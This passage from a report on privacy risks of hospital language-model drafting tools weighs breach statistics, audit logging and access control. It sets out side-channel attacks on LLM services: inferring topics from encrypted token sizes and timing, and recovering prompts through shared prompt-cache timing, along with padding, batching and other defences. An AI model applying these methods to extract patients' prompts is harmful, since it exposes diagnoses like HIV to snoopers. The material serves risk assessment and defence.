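| Hacking or IT incident | 500 or more people | 534 | 241,582,022 |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 500 or more people | 108 | 1,256,501 |
| Hacking or IT incident | Under 500 people | 885 | 76,693 |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | Under 500 people | 69,773 | 196,567 |

Across large and small breaches, unauthorised access or disclosure made up about 93% of reports but 0.6% of the people affected. Hacking made up 2% of reports and over 99% of the people. One ransomware attack affected about 192 million people, but even without it, hacking accounts for about 97% of the people affected. The small cases of unauthorised access affected fewer than three people each on average.

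But the category includes more than employees who looked up relatives and co-workers. It also covers a letter sent to the wrong patient, a test result attached to the wrong record, and a company that accidentally posted data on its website. HHS does not say how many reports fall under each, so its figures cannot be used to separate error from malice. Paper was also the main location of the information in 60% of the small breaches, and misdirected paper letters did not involve a language model.

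In the healthcare chapter of Verizon's full *2026 DBIR* (2026), insiders were behind 19% of 1,438 confirmed breaches and outsiders behind 81%. A year earlier the shares were 30% and 67%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches, by the numbers*. An older Verizon study, summarised by Dissent (2018) in *Verizon 2018 Protected Health Information Data Breach Report*, found insiders in 58% of incidents and described healthcare as the only industry where they were the biggest threat. The older figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because it includes incidents without a confirmed disclosure, but the decline is large.

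Most of the internal breaches in Verizon's healthcare data seem to have been mistakes. Verizon analysed the types of error in 186 breaches, and the most common were sending data to the wrong recipient, losing devices and misconfiguring systems. If staff made all of these errors, the errors account for roughly two-thirds of the 273 or so internal breaches. The rest would include deliberate misuse, but the chapter gives no figure for it.

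Verizon probably misses a lot of snooping. It gets its data from sources such as forensics firms, police and insurers, and a hospital has little reason to call a forensics firm when a nurse reads a neighbour's chart. Almost all the motives it records in healthcare are financial, so curiosity can explain few of its cases. Yet in November 2026 the British data protection regulator announced that health organisations had sent it over 300 reports of unauthorised access so far that year (ICO, *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). Some staff had viewed the records of people they knew. The regulator's chief executive wrote to more than 200 health leaders asking for personal assurance that their safeguards worked.

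The claim by Tahera and colleagues therefore holds if persistence means frequency, but not if it means the number of patients harmed. Many of the frequent cases are postal errors, which involve an adversary only in a weak sense. Neither source counts leaks from language models separately, so neither provides direct evidence for the claim about hospital models in particular.

Breach statistics leave out some insider access. Under US rules, it is not a breach if a staff member unintentionally sees patient data in good faith and within the scope of their authority, provided no further improper use or disclosure follows. The administrator who finds Ms Marsh's letter while repairing the drafting tool may well fall under this exception, so her hospital might have nothing to report even though her neighbour now knows that she has HIV.

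Language models could also make the typical insider breach larger. A nurse who looks up a cousin exposes one person, but the Johns Hopkins worker exposed 3,182 with an upload, and a folder of old prompts may contain data on as many. A small trend in 2025 is consistent with the counts above. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* gives a 78.7% fall in the number of people affected, but a 17.4% rise in incidents of unauthorised access or disclosure. A hospital that tracks only the number of people affected may therefore overlook breaches by its own staff.

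### Running the model inside the hospital

One response is to keep the data away from outside companies. Goh and colleagues note that privacy rules often lead health organisations to favour models they can run locally. If Ms Marsh's hospital runs its model locally, no provider can read her notes, keep them in an abuse-monitoring log or pass them on, and her doctors have less need to trust a contract they cannot check.

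The HHS figures give some support to this choice. Business associates, such as cloud providers, filed 16% of the large breach reports in 2024, but their breaches affected 85% of the people. The attack on 192 million people accounts for most of that share. Without it, their breaches still affected an average of about 142,000 people each, against 68,000 for hospitals and other care providers. A company that serves many hospitals holds their patients' data in one place. But care providers filed 76% of the large reports, so a hospital that takes its model back in-house cannot assume that it will defend a server better. Comparing the two groups' breach rates would require the number of organisations in each, which HHS does not give.

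Local hosting also changes who inside the hospital can read the prompts. With an outside provider, the hospital's administrators can see the notes only where they pass through the hospital's own software. With a local model, one small team, or even one person at a small hospital, may control the server's memory, caches, logs and logging software, and so can turn on debug logging or save a memory snapshot without anyone else's permission.

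A model server puts Ms Marsh's notes in a second place, with separate access. Some administrators can already reach the database behind the record system, but a hospital usually has rules and monitoring for that database and may have neither for a new model server. Different people may also maintain the server, such as data scientists who have no reason to open patient charts.

An intruder who steals an administrator's password can read whatever the administrator could, so the local team's access also affects the risk from outside attackers. In the large breaches of 2024, network servers were the main location of the data for 98% of the people affected.

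### Access rights

Role-based access control ties each person's permissions to their job. In the record system, a ward nurse may open the charts of patients on the ward, while a billing clerk may see only what an invoice requires. These limits apply only within the record system. Once the drafting tool has copied a patient's notes into a prompt, anyone who can open the files on the model's server can read them, whatever their role.

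The server therefore needs roles of its own. An administrator who restarts it needs error codes, timings and token counts, but rarely the text. The hospital can reserve the text for a second role, which staff receive for a few hours after a colleague approves the reason. Goh and colleagues apply the same principle, least privilege, to the model, so that a drafting tool has access only to the data and functions its task requires. If the tool can fetch only the chart of the patient being discharged, a curious employee cannot use it to search other patients' charts.

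Hospitals also have to remove people's access when they leave the job. The Ontario hospital closed the physician's email account, but nobody removed him from the meeting group, which was a separate permission. Similarly, a former data scientist may still have a model server's shared password or access key on a laptop.

Role-based access offers less protection against server administrators. Someone with full control of a server can usually read any file on it, change the roles and edit the logs. Splitting these powers between two people helps, but a hospital with only one administrator cannot do this.

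### Audit logs and how long to keep them

Some staff must have access, so the next safeguard is a record of how they use it. An audit log lists who opened which data and when. It does not block access by itself, but it lets the hospital identify an employee who looked up a neighbour, which may deter staff who know about the log. The hospital should keep a model server's log on a separate system, where the server's administrator cannot change it.

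An audit log is of little use if nobody reads it. US rules require regular review, but in 2024 HHS investigators found organisations that reviewed activity records only occasionally, only after an incident, or not at all. Volume is part of the difficulty. According to Bluesight's *Privacy Trends Report 2026* (2026), the average hospital generates 60 million auditable events a month and reviews about 1,000 of them. Bluesight is a vendor with an interest in making the gap look wide, but even if hospitals reviewed ten times as many events, almost all would go unread. Software can flag suspicious patterns, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname, but only if the log shows which patient each event concerned.

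That requirement can lead hospitals to record too much. The simplest way to show what Dr Okafor asked the model is to store the whole prompt, which puts Ms Marsh's notes in the audit log. After a year, the log could hold the searchable histories of thousands of patients, open to security analysts who have no reason to see a chart. A snooper in the record system has to open charts one at a time and leaves an entry for each, but a single search of the stored prompts for "HIV" would find Ms Marsh and everyone else with the diagnosis.

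A safer audit log records the employee, the patient's number, the time and the template version. It can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt, so that an investigator can check whether a particular prompt is the one the server received without the log keeping the text. The hospital can usually rebuild the prompt from the notes in the chart. This fails if someone has edited the notes since, and it does not recover the model's answer, so some hospitals will want to keep the text for a while. The patient's number is still sensitive because colleagues can look it up, as the Weill Cornell case illustrates.

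Hospitals can limit what any of these readers find by deleting text quickly. Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, destroys its recordings of conversations between clinicians and patients after 30 days, according to Policy Options (2026). Those patients also agree to let the AI model train on their data, so the 30-day limit may not cover every copy. At a hospital with its own model server, backups and exported traces need the same deletion deadline as the original log.

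Hospitals need to keep records of who used which data much longer than they keep prompts. Weill Cornell discovered its case eleven weeks after the last upload. If it had deleted these records after 30 days, the ones covering the uploads would have been gone before anyone knew to look for them.

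## Someone watching the encrypted network traffic

An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the encrypted messages that travel between the hospital and the model. TLS leaves the size and timing of each message visible, and a streamed answer gives the observer hundreds of messages to measure. Deleting old prompts and reviewing audit logs does not prevent this, because the observer never touches the hospital's systems.

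### Why the size of a message follows its text

TLS 1.3 combines every byte of a message with one byte of a random-looking stream that only the two endpoints can generate. The encrypted text is therefore as long as the original, apart from a small fixed addition. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Here the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the readable message, and C is the fixed amount added. When the server streams Dr Okafor's letter, this relation holds for each piece separately.

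Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, measured how much message sizes reveal on the services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek's chatbot sent one token per message, wrapped in a constant 102 bytes of packaging, so an observer can subtract 102 from the size of each message to get the number of characters in its token. The word "severability" shows up as 5 and 7, because DeepSeek's model splits it into "sever" and "ability". DeepSeek's API, the interface through which other software uses the model, often packs two or three tokens into a message, but an observer can still work out their combined length. A message of 804 bytes is about three times as long as one with a single token, so it must contain three. Subtracting 264 bytes of packaging for each token leaves 12 characters across the three.

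An observer can learn very little from the length of one token, since thousands of words have seven letters, but several hundred lengths in a row narrow the possibilities a great deal. In 2024 a research team trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from sequences of token lengths, and according to Microsoft the model could recover the answer in many cases.

Timing is a second signal. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which the server drafts several tokens, the model checks them, and the server sends the accepted ones together. Predictable passages therefore arrive in larger bursts than difficult ones. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of four such schemes. Even with the model set to vary its answers, the attackers were right between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the scheme, compared with 2% for guessing. Shared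 caches also affect timing, but another customer is better placed to exploit that than someone on the network.

### Picking out one topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could tell when someone asked about one subject, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical and cached text would not distort the timing.

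For each answer, they recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages. They trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest, and held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for the test. The classifiers had never seen those 20 phrasings, although all 100 asked much the same thing.

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into a single score, on which a perfect classifier gets 100% and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (They write that 17 models passed 98%, which does not match their table of results.) Its scores were between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models and between 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova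 models.

For most models the message sizes did nearly all the work. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sizes alone gave 98.6% and timing alone 76.7%.

### What one false alarm does to the result

In that test, conversations about money laundering made up almost half of the total. They make up a far smaller share of real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results for an observer who watches 10,000 other conversations for every one about the topic. For 17 models, they project that the classifier would still catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning that every conversation it flagged would be about money laundering.

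To check this, we need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. With recall R and false-alarm rate F:

precision = R / (R + 10,000 × F)

Because the formula multiplies F by 10,000, even a tiny F can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Precision is 100% only if F is exactly zero, which no finite test can establish. By the usual statistical rule, if a classifier raises no false alarms in n conversations, its true F is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Even if the test had included all 11,716 Quora questions, F could still be as high as about 3 in 11,716, which would put precision at about 4% at 10% recall.

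The test was probably much smaller than that. McDonald and Bar Or don't state how many Quora questions it contained, and they describe assigning all of them to training and validation, which would leave none for the test. But three of OpenAI's models and one of Alibaba's have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, and four other models have 2.3% at 10% recall. The formula gives exactly these figures for a single false alarm among 2,343 questions, which is 20% of 11,716, the same share that they held back from the phrasings.

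| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 other conversations | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as projected | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 2,343 (one false alarm in the likely test) | 4.3 | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| 3 in 11,716 (upper limit if the test used every question) | 2.6 | 3.8% | 16.3% |
| 3 in 2,343 (upper limit for the likely test) | 12.8 | 0.8% | 3.8% |

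One misclassified question, such as one about rainbows, makes the difference between 100% and 10.5%. In the worst case the likely test allows, fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

That is a limit, not an estimate. The attack produced no false alarms at low recall for seventeen models, so it is unlikely that all of them are near the limit. However, McDonald and Bar Or report only the best classifier for each model, which favours lucky results. They also collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, about 109,000 of them on other subjects. This set would have allowed a much tighter estimate, but they used it to show that the attack improves with more training data and did not report precision for it. They advise readers to interpret the projections conservatively.

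Someone who watches only a hospital's drafting tool does not have to search through 10,000 unrelated conversations. Suppose there are 200 other letters for each one about a patient with HIV. At 10% recall and one false alarm per 2,343 other letters, just over half of the flagged letters would be correct. But discharge letters resemble one another far more than a question about money laundering resembles a question about plant cells, so false alarms would be more common. If the classifier wrongly flagged one letter in a hundred, precision would drop to about 5%. A flag would then be weak evidence about any one patient, but it would still raise the chance that the letter concerned HIV about tenfold.

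### Reconstructing a medical conversation

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the text as well as the topic. The attacker first uses the victim's application like any other customer and records thousands of questions and answers with the traffic they produce. A program then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic is most similar to the traffic captured from the victim. A language model writes an answer in the style of those conversations, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's messages. Another model predicts the question. The attacker sends the predicted question to the application and checks whether the resulting traffic is closer to the victim's.

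They tested the attack on 1,200 conversations, half medical and half legal, which cost about $55 in fees and used about 230 hours of GPU time. Each medical question described a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. They report an average success rate of 95%, counting an attack as successful when the recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds for the medical conversations, because the medical questions all followed one format. The recorded questions that the program retrieved were therefore already 94% similar in meaning to the victim's, and after the attack the similarity was between 94% and 96%. Measured character by character, it rose from 60% to between 64% and 70%. The attack had more room to improve on the answers, whose character-level similarity rose from 32% to 85% in the best setting but only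 to 33% in the worst.

Text similarity is also a poor measure of lost privacy. Two letters that differ only in the diagnosis are almost identical, but the diagnosis is what Ms Marsh wants to keep private. In a simpler experiment from the same study that comes closer to her concern, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten diseases a conversation was about. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

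| Service under observation | Accuracy from the number of tokens arriving together | Accuracy with token lengths as well |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% |
| Chat site built on a GPT model | 11.2% | 92.0% |
| Chat site on the researchers' own vLLM server | 77.7% | 91.6% |
| API on the researchers' own vLLM server | 76.5% | 87.4% |

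The two GPT rows matter most to a hospital that buys or builds its own interface. OpenAI's API sent mostly two tokens per message, which hid some of the detail. The chat site passed the text on to the user one token at a time, so an observer between the site and the user saw the detail the API had hidden, and accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. Padding added by the provider has the same weakness because it protects only the provider's own connection.

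Zhang and colleagues sorted applications into seven types of deployment and found full defences only in the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. An observer of that traffic sees just padded messages of several thousand bytes. A drafting tool like the one in Groningen instead uses a provider's API or, as in Aarau, the hospital's own server, and both are among the less protected types.

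The experiment's results do not apply directly to discharge letters. The ten-disease question practically asks the model to name the diagnosis, whereas a letter mentions several conditions along with drugs, results and appointments. The text recovery experiments also cut conversations off at 300 tokens, and performance fell as texts got longer. A letter after nine days in hospital is likely to exceed 300 tokens.

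### When the list of answers is fixed

A classifier that chooses among ten diseases has no "none of these" option. Testing it only on conversations from categories on which the attacker has trained is called a closed-world test. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) states that it makes this closed-world assumption and that it also assumes the observer can tell where each conversation begins and ends.

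Their benchmark contains encrypted traffic from 60,000 conversations, recorded by sending 60 prompts to each of 10 models in 100 separate sessions. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The model's name is not patient data, but an attacker like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study needs it to collect matching examples.

The classifier was less successful at recognising which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as summarisation, code or mathematics. The abstract gives an accuracy of 76.7%, but the detailed results show 65.1% using all the traffic and 67.4% using only the answers, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The lower figures are safer to use because they come from a test on prompts the classifier had never seen. Summarisation, the category closest to discharge letters, was the easiest to recognise, and the classifier found about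 80% of those requests.

None of the 60 prompts was clinical, and the models were small, openly available ones running on the researchers' own server, without any provider's padding. The results are therefore better evidence of the underlying leak than of how any commercial service behaves. They do give some support to a claim Tahera and colleagues made without evidence, that an observer can learn something about a prompt from its size. The encrypted requests, without the answers, were enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time. A long stay with many notes produces a large request, so an observer might be able to tell Ms Marsh's nine-day stay from an overnight admission.

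Pouryousef and colleagues also tested teams of AI agents, which split a task between them and call a model many times. The ten kinds of task tested included clinical reasoning. From the agents' traffic with the model, the classifier identified the task about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. A hospital that replaces a single drafting request with a team of agents would give an observer more traffic to measure.

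A drafting tool is closer to a closed world than a general chatbot is, because every request produces the same kind of document. An observer already knows that the text is a discharge letter, but the range of possible contents is still open. If a classifier's training data included no letters about pneumonia and HIV together, it will still assign such a letter one of the labels it was trained on, and the observer cannot tell that the label is wrong.

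### A colleague as the observer

The attacker in these studies needs access to the application the victim uses, so outsiders seem able to carry out the attack only when the application is public. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a coworker who uses the same tool, becomes curious about other people's conversations and monitors the network they use.

In a hospital, this coworker might be another physician on Ms Marsh's ward, who can use the drafting tool, knows what its letters look like and knows which morning she went home. An outsider can't read patient names in encrypted traffic, but this physician can infer that a request leaving Dr Okafor's computer shortly before Ms Marsh's discharge is probably about her. If a central server sends the requests for the whole hospital, timing is weaker evidence, because requests for several patients may leave at about the same time.

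The physician would still need many recorded conversations and a way to capture other computers' traffic. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 to 10,000 recorded conversations per service for training and testing. A physician writing ten letters a day would need 500 working days to produce 5,000. A computer on a wired network does not ordinarily receive its neighbours' traffic, so the physician would also need access to network equipment or a poorly secured wireless connection.

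A colleague who wants to know about Ms Marsh might record network traffic rather than open her chart because, unlike recording traffic, opening the chart leaves an entry in the audit log. A network administrator already has the equipment, but one who also runs the hospital's model server would have no reason to analyze message sizes.

### Padding, batching and decoy messages

Hiding the sizes is possible but has drawbacks. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, using the combined measure on which their best classifiers scored 98% or more.

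| Defence | How it works | Score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The server adds meaningless text of varying length to each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra data and a changed message format |
| Batching | The server sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Decoy messages | The server mixes in fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

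The researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it was both easy to attack and hard to protect. Batching protected most other models considerably more, and they do not know why.

Even small reductions like these matter near the top of the scale. Two undefended models with scores of 93.4% and 91.2% had a projected precision of 100% at 5% recall and 2.3% at 10% recall, again because of one false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding probably removes the practical risk. That is reasonable for an observer looking for one rare topic in a public chatbot's traffic, but less convincing for a hospital, where the sensitive topic is more common.

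Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues simulated padding, the observer could still use the number of tokens that arrived together, and accuracy fell to the level in the first column of their results above. It was 11% on the GPT-4o API, hardly better than guessing, but 73% to 78% on services where the model produces several tokens at once. In their simulations of decoys, adding one for every five real messages left accuracy at about 90% or higher in four of six settings. With as many decoys as real messages, it fell to between 12% and 39%.

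The strongest defence would be to send messages of equal size at a constant rate, which hides both signals but uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the answer. Sending a discharge letter as one finished message uses less bandwidth. Streaming spares people from waiting at an empty screen, but Dr Okafor can see another patient while the model writes. An observer then learns the letter's approximate length and how long it took, but not the sequence of token lengths. Microsoft recommends non-streaming services to users worried about this attack. Total length still reveals some information, as Pouryousef and colleagues identified the prompt category 37% of the time from the volume of the answer alone. Rounding every letter up to a standard size would remove most of this information.

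After McDonald and Bar Or reported the attack to providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models, introduced protection in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. All the results in *Whisper Leak* predate these fixes, so they overstate the current risk at these four companies. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

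It is hard to say how much they overstate it. Microsoft reports that it verified its own fix on Azure and no longer considers the attack a practical risk there. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues still described OpenAI's API as protected only by batching, perhaps because they had collected their data earlier. The 2026 benchmark did not include commercial services. A hospital can test its own tool by recording a few streamed letters on its network and checking whether the message sizes still vary with the text. It should record both at the user's end and on the connection to the provider, because a chat interface may undo the padding.

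Microsoft also suggests using a VPN, which sends all of a computer's traffic through one encrypted tunnel. This helps a physician working from a café, because someone on the café's Wi-Fi no longer sees a separate connection to the model, although the VPN operator does.

### Traffic that someone can decrypt later

These attacks all leave the encryption intact. In December 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. These newer encryption methods rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan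 to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for a faster transition. Many hospitals rent their models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A provider's upgrade protects a connection only if the hospital's software also supports post-quantum cryptography.

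The threat is urgent because traffic recorded today could be decrypted later. In a TLS handshake, two computers agree on secret keys using mathematics that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone who later finds a way to reverse it can work out the keys to recorded connections and read the messages. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, which matters to hospitals because they tend to keep equipment for a long time.

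Medical records stay sensitive for a long time. Ms Marsh can replace a stolen bank card within days, but she will have HIV for the rest of her life. If someone records the encrypted request on the day of her discharge and decrypts it fifteen years later, they will have all nine days of notes, including details that her letter left out. She would be 76, and the notes could still affect her, her partner and anyone else they mention.

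Post-quantum encryption does not hide message sizes. It changes how the two computers agree on their keys, but the encrypted text is still as long as the original. A hospital that has upgraded its connections still has to pad its streamed letters or send each one in a single piece.

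## Another customer on the same model server

Padding hides an answer from a network observer, but another customer of the same model service does not need to see the hospital's traffic. If the server shares one cache among all customers, that customer can send guesses at Ms Marsh's prompt and tell from how the server responds whether somebody has already sent the same words.

### Why a repeated opening gets a faster answer

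Prompt caching lets a server skip reprocessing a prompt opening it has already processed, and the time saved is easy to measure. Addagada (2026) timed this in *Governing the KV Cache* on a data-centre graphics processor running a seven-billion-parameter model. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the opening was not cached and 32.8 milliseconds when it was. With an opening of 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, a smaller gap because the server had less work to skip.

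The cache identifies text by its content, regardless of who sent it. vLLM, for instance, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and calculates a short code for each block from its tokens and the code of the block before. If two customers' prompts begin with the same blocks, those blocks get the same codes, and the server reuses the first customer's computation for the second until it reaches a block that differs.

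Reuse can also change the order of the queue. By default, the serving program SGLang handles waiting requests in order of how much of their text is already in the cache, longest match first. A request can therefore overtake earlier ones, and a customer who sent them all can see which answer came back early.

Some providers charge less for cached tokens, so they report in each reply how many tokens came from the cache. A customer can then detect reuse without timing the replies.

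### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

PromptPeek, an attack built by Wu and colleagues, relies on the order in which the server answers queued requests. The attacker's program begins with the start of the victim's prompt, which it already knows or has guessed, and uses its own language model to suggest likely next tokens. It sends these guesses along with filler requests, which keep the server busy so that the guesses have to wait. The server answers a correct guess sooner than a wrong one because the correct guess matches one more token of the victim's cached prompt. The program adds that token to the text it has so far and repeats the process.

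The attack is practical because it confirms each token separately. If each of ten tokens had 100 plausible candidates, there would be 100^10 possible combinations, but an attacker who can confirm each token before guessing the next needs at most 1,000 guesses.

Wu and colleagues tested three levels of prior knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | What the attacker was after | Prompts recovered in full or in part | Average share of the text recovered |
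|---|---|---|---|
| The template | What the user had filled in | 99% | 99% |
| What the user had filled in, and the answer | The template | 98% | 91% |
| Neither | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |

The success rates include partial recoveries, so the last row overstates the attack's success. One of the three test sets had 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace. Without prior knowledge, the attack recovered 56 of them completely and 102 partly, and it failed on 22. The tests ran a model of 13 billion parameters on one server with a single graphics processor, and for these figures only one simulated victim was sending prompts. A commercial service has many servers, and an attacker learns nothing from a guess that reaches a different machine from the victim's request.

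The number of guesses an attacker needs depends heavily on the words. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the first part of "Frankish" took 4,093 without background knowledge and 24 with it. If the attacker cannot guess a token, the attack ends, because guessing each later token depends on knowing the ones before it. An unusual drug name in Ms Marsh's notes could therefore protect the text that follows.

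### What a fixed template gives away

In one test, the template asked for a body-mass calculation with exercise and meal plans, and left blanks for gender, age, weight and height. An attacker who knew the template needed 60 guesses to learn that the user was male, 35 years old, weighed 90 kilograms and was 5 feet 9 inches tall. This excludes the filler requests. The method needs more than 16 of these before and after each round of guesses, so if the researchers tested one guess per round, the total was about 2,000 requests, which is still a small number for a program to send.

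Epic keeps secret the wording of the fixed discharge template used in Groningen, but the second row of the table suggests it may not stay secret, because a doctor who uses the tool knows both the input notes and the output letter. The patient's data follows the template. If the prompt keeps the order in which Mehri and colleagues list its contents, the demographic data, principal problem and problem list come before the notes. These fields are short and have few possible values. A colleague who knows that Ms Marsh is 61 and had pneumonia could work out the text before the problem list in very few guesses, and HIV would be a short entry in that list. The free-text notes are safer, because an attacker can confirm a word on the third page only by getting every word before it right.

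Addagada distinguishes between reconstructing a text and confirming a suspicion. Because vLLM reuses only whole blocks, an attacker who knows nothing about the text has to guess 16 tokens at once. With a typical vocabulary there are about 10^83 possibilities, which rules out working through free text. But someone who knows the template and suspects a particular value can fill in the whole block and test it with a single request. Ms Marsh's neighbour would need to confirm only one word of her letter. An attacker who knows the template but has no particular diagnosis in mind could test a list of 500 in at most 500 requests.

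However, the adversary must be able to send text that begins exactly like the hospital's prompt. Someone who can only click the drafting button cannot choose the text. A chat window that runs on the same model usually puts its own instructions first, so text typed there would not match the start of the hospital's prompt. The realistic adversary is someone with direct access to the model, such as a data scientist with an access key or anyone who finds an unprotected address on the hospital's own server.

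A match also shows only that somebody sent the text. Many people using a public service could fit the description of a 61-year-old woman with pneumonia and HIV, but few patients on a hospital's server would, and if the template includes the patient's name, the match identifies her. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises operators to treat a disclosure as more serious when a small group of users shares the cache than when a large group does. Removing names before the text reaches the model, as the team in Aarau did, makes a match harder to link to a person.

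### Medical questions

The best-known medical result comes from *InputSnatch*, a 2024 study that also used templates and filled in one field at a time. According to Addagada, with realistic limits on time and the number of requests, it recovered the disease in 62% of cases but the symptom description in only 13.5%. The difference makes sense because diseases come from a list, while people describe symptoms in their own words.

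In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran a version of the attack on their own server. The attack had to find both a hidden name and a hidden medical condition, each with 500 possible values. It succeeded 59.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, 34.2% on one with eight billion, and never on one with 1.8 billion. EarlyBird, a 2024 attack that measures the delay to find the next token, succeeded 92.4%, 33.4% and 6.2% of the time on the same models, respectively. A larger model takes longer to process a prompt, so reuse saves more time and is easier to distinguish from noise. This counts against using larger models to draft discharge letters, although model size may matter less on a busy commercial service than on a test server.

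Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough in meaning. The attacker no longer has to match the exact words, and the difference in speed is larger because the server skips the model entirely. Yan and Zhang filled such a cache with questions on medical topics and had an attacker guess which of ten topics someone had asked about. The attacker was right 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A semantic cache is poorly suited to discharge letters, because a reused letter would contain another patient's details. It is more likely to be used in a hospital's chatbot for patients.

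### Busy servers and repeated probes

Other users' requests also affect how long an answer takes, and on a busy server this can hide the time saved by the cache. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a vLLM server that real people were using at the time. He compared the delays for cached and uncached texts and expressed the difference as an effect size, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical variation. The effect size was 0.78 with normal traffic and fell to 0.21 when he added two programs that sent requests continuously. It was 0.14 with four programs and 0.08 with eight, but these later declines were too small to distinguish from chance.

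The study also counted how often the cached text got the faster answer in a single comparison. This happened 79% of the time with normal traffic and 63.3% with two extra programs, where 50% would mean that the delay contained no information. An attacker can improve on this by repeating the comparison and going with the majority. If a single comparison is right with probability p, the majority of nine is right with probability:

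P = Σ C(9, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, over i from 5 to 9

Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the nine comparisons are right.

| Comparisons | Normal traffic | Two extra programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 63% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 5 | 93% | 74% |
| 9 | 98% | 80% |

By this calculation, heavy traffic makes the attack slower and less certain but does not stop it. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and that the attacker's own requests leave the cache unchanged, and neither is likely to be true. Bursts of traffic can affect several comparisons in a row. More importantly, the first probe puts the guessed text into the cache. Until that entry expires, every later probe of the same guess gets a fast answer, whether or not the hospital ever sent those words. A colleague who wants to know whether Ms Marsh has HIV may get only one clean attempt, so the first row of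 the table is a better guide than the last. Sun and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each guess with a similar text that only the attacker had sent, which takes more requests.

Abu Bakar found that the drop also occurred on a vLLM setup spread over two machines, where the effect size fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two trials with SGLang were inconclusive. PromptPeek ran on SGLang and used the order of the answers, so the vLLM results are weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues found that PromptPeek recovered about the same length of text with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent roughly 2,700 requests an hour. With more users it recovered less, because new requests pushed old entries out of the cache sooner.

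A hospital's drafting tool handles far fewer requests than that, so its server is likely to be quiet, which helps an attacker. But its prompts are much longer. If Ms Marsh's prompt takes up ten gigabytes, an 80-gigabyte graphics processor that also holds the model can store only a handful of such prompts. On a busy morning, her notes might leave the cache within the hour, unless the server moves old entries to other storage. Abu Bakar warns operators not to rely on traffic as a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet time. Caches that last up to 24 hours, like those of newer OpenAI models on Azure, may still hold her notes at night.

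### Who shares a cache today

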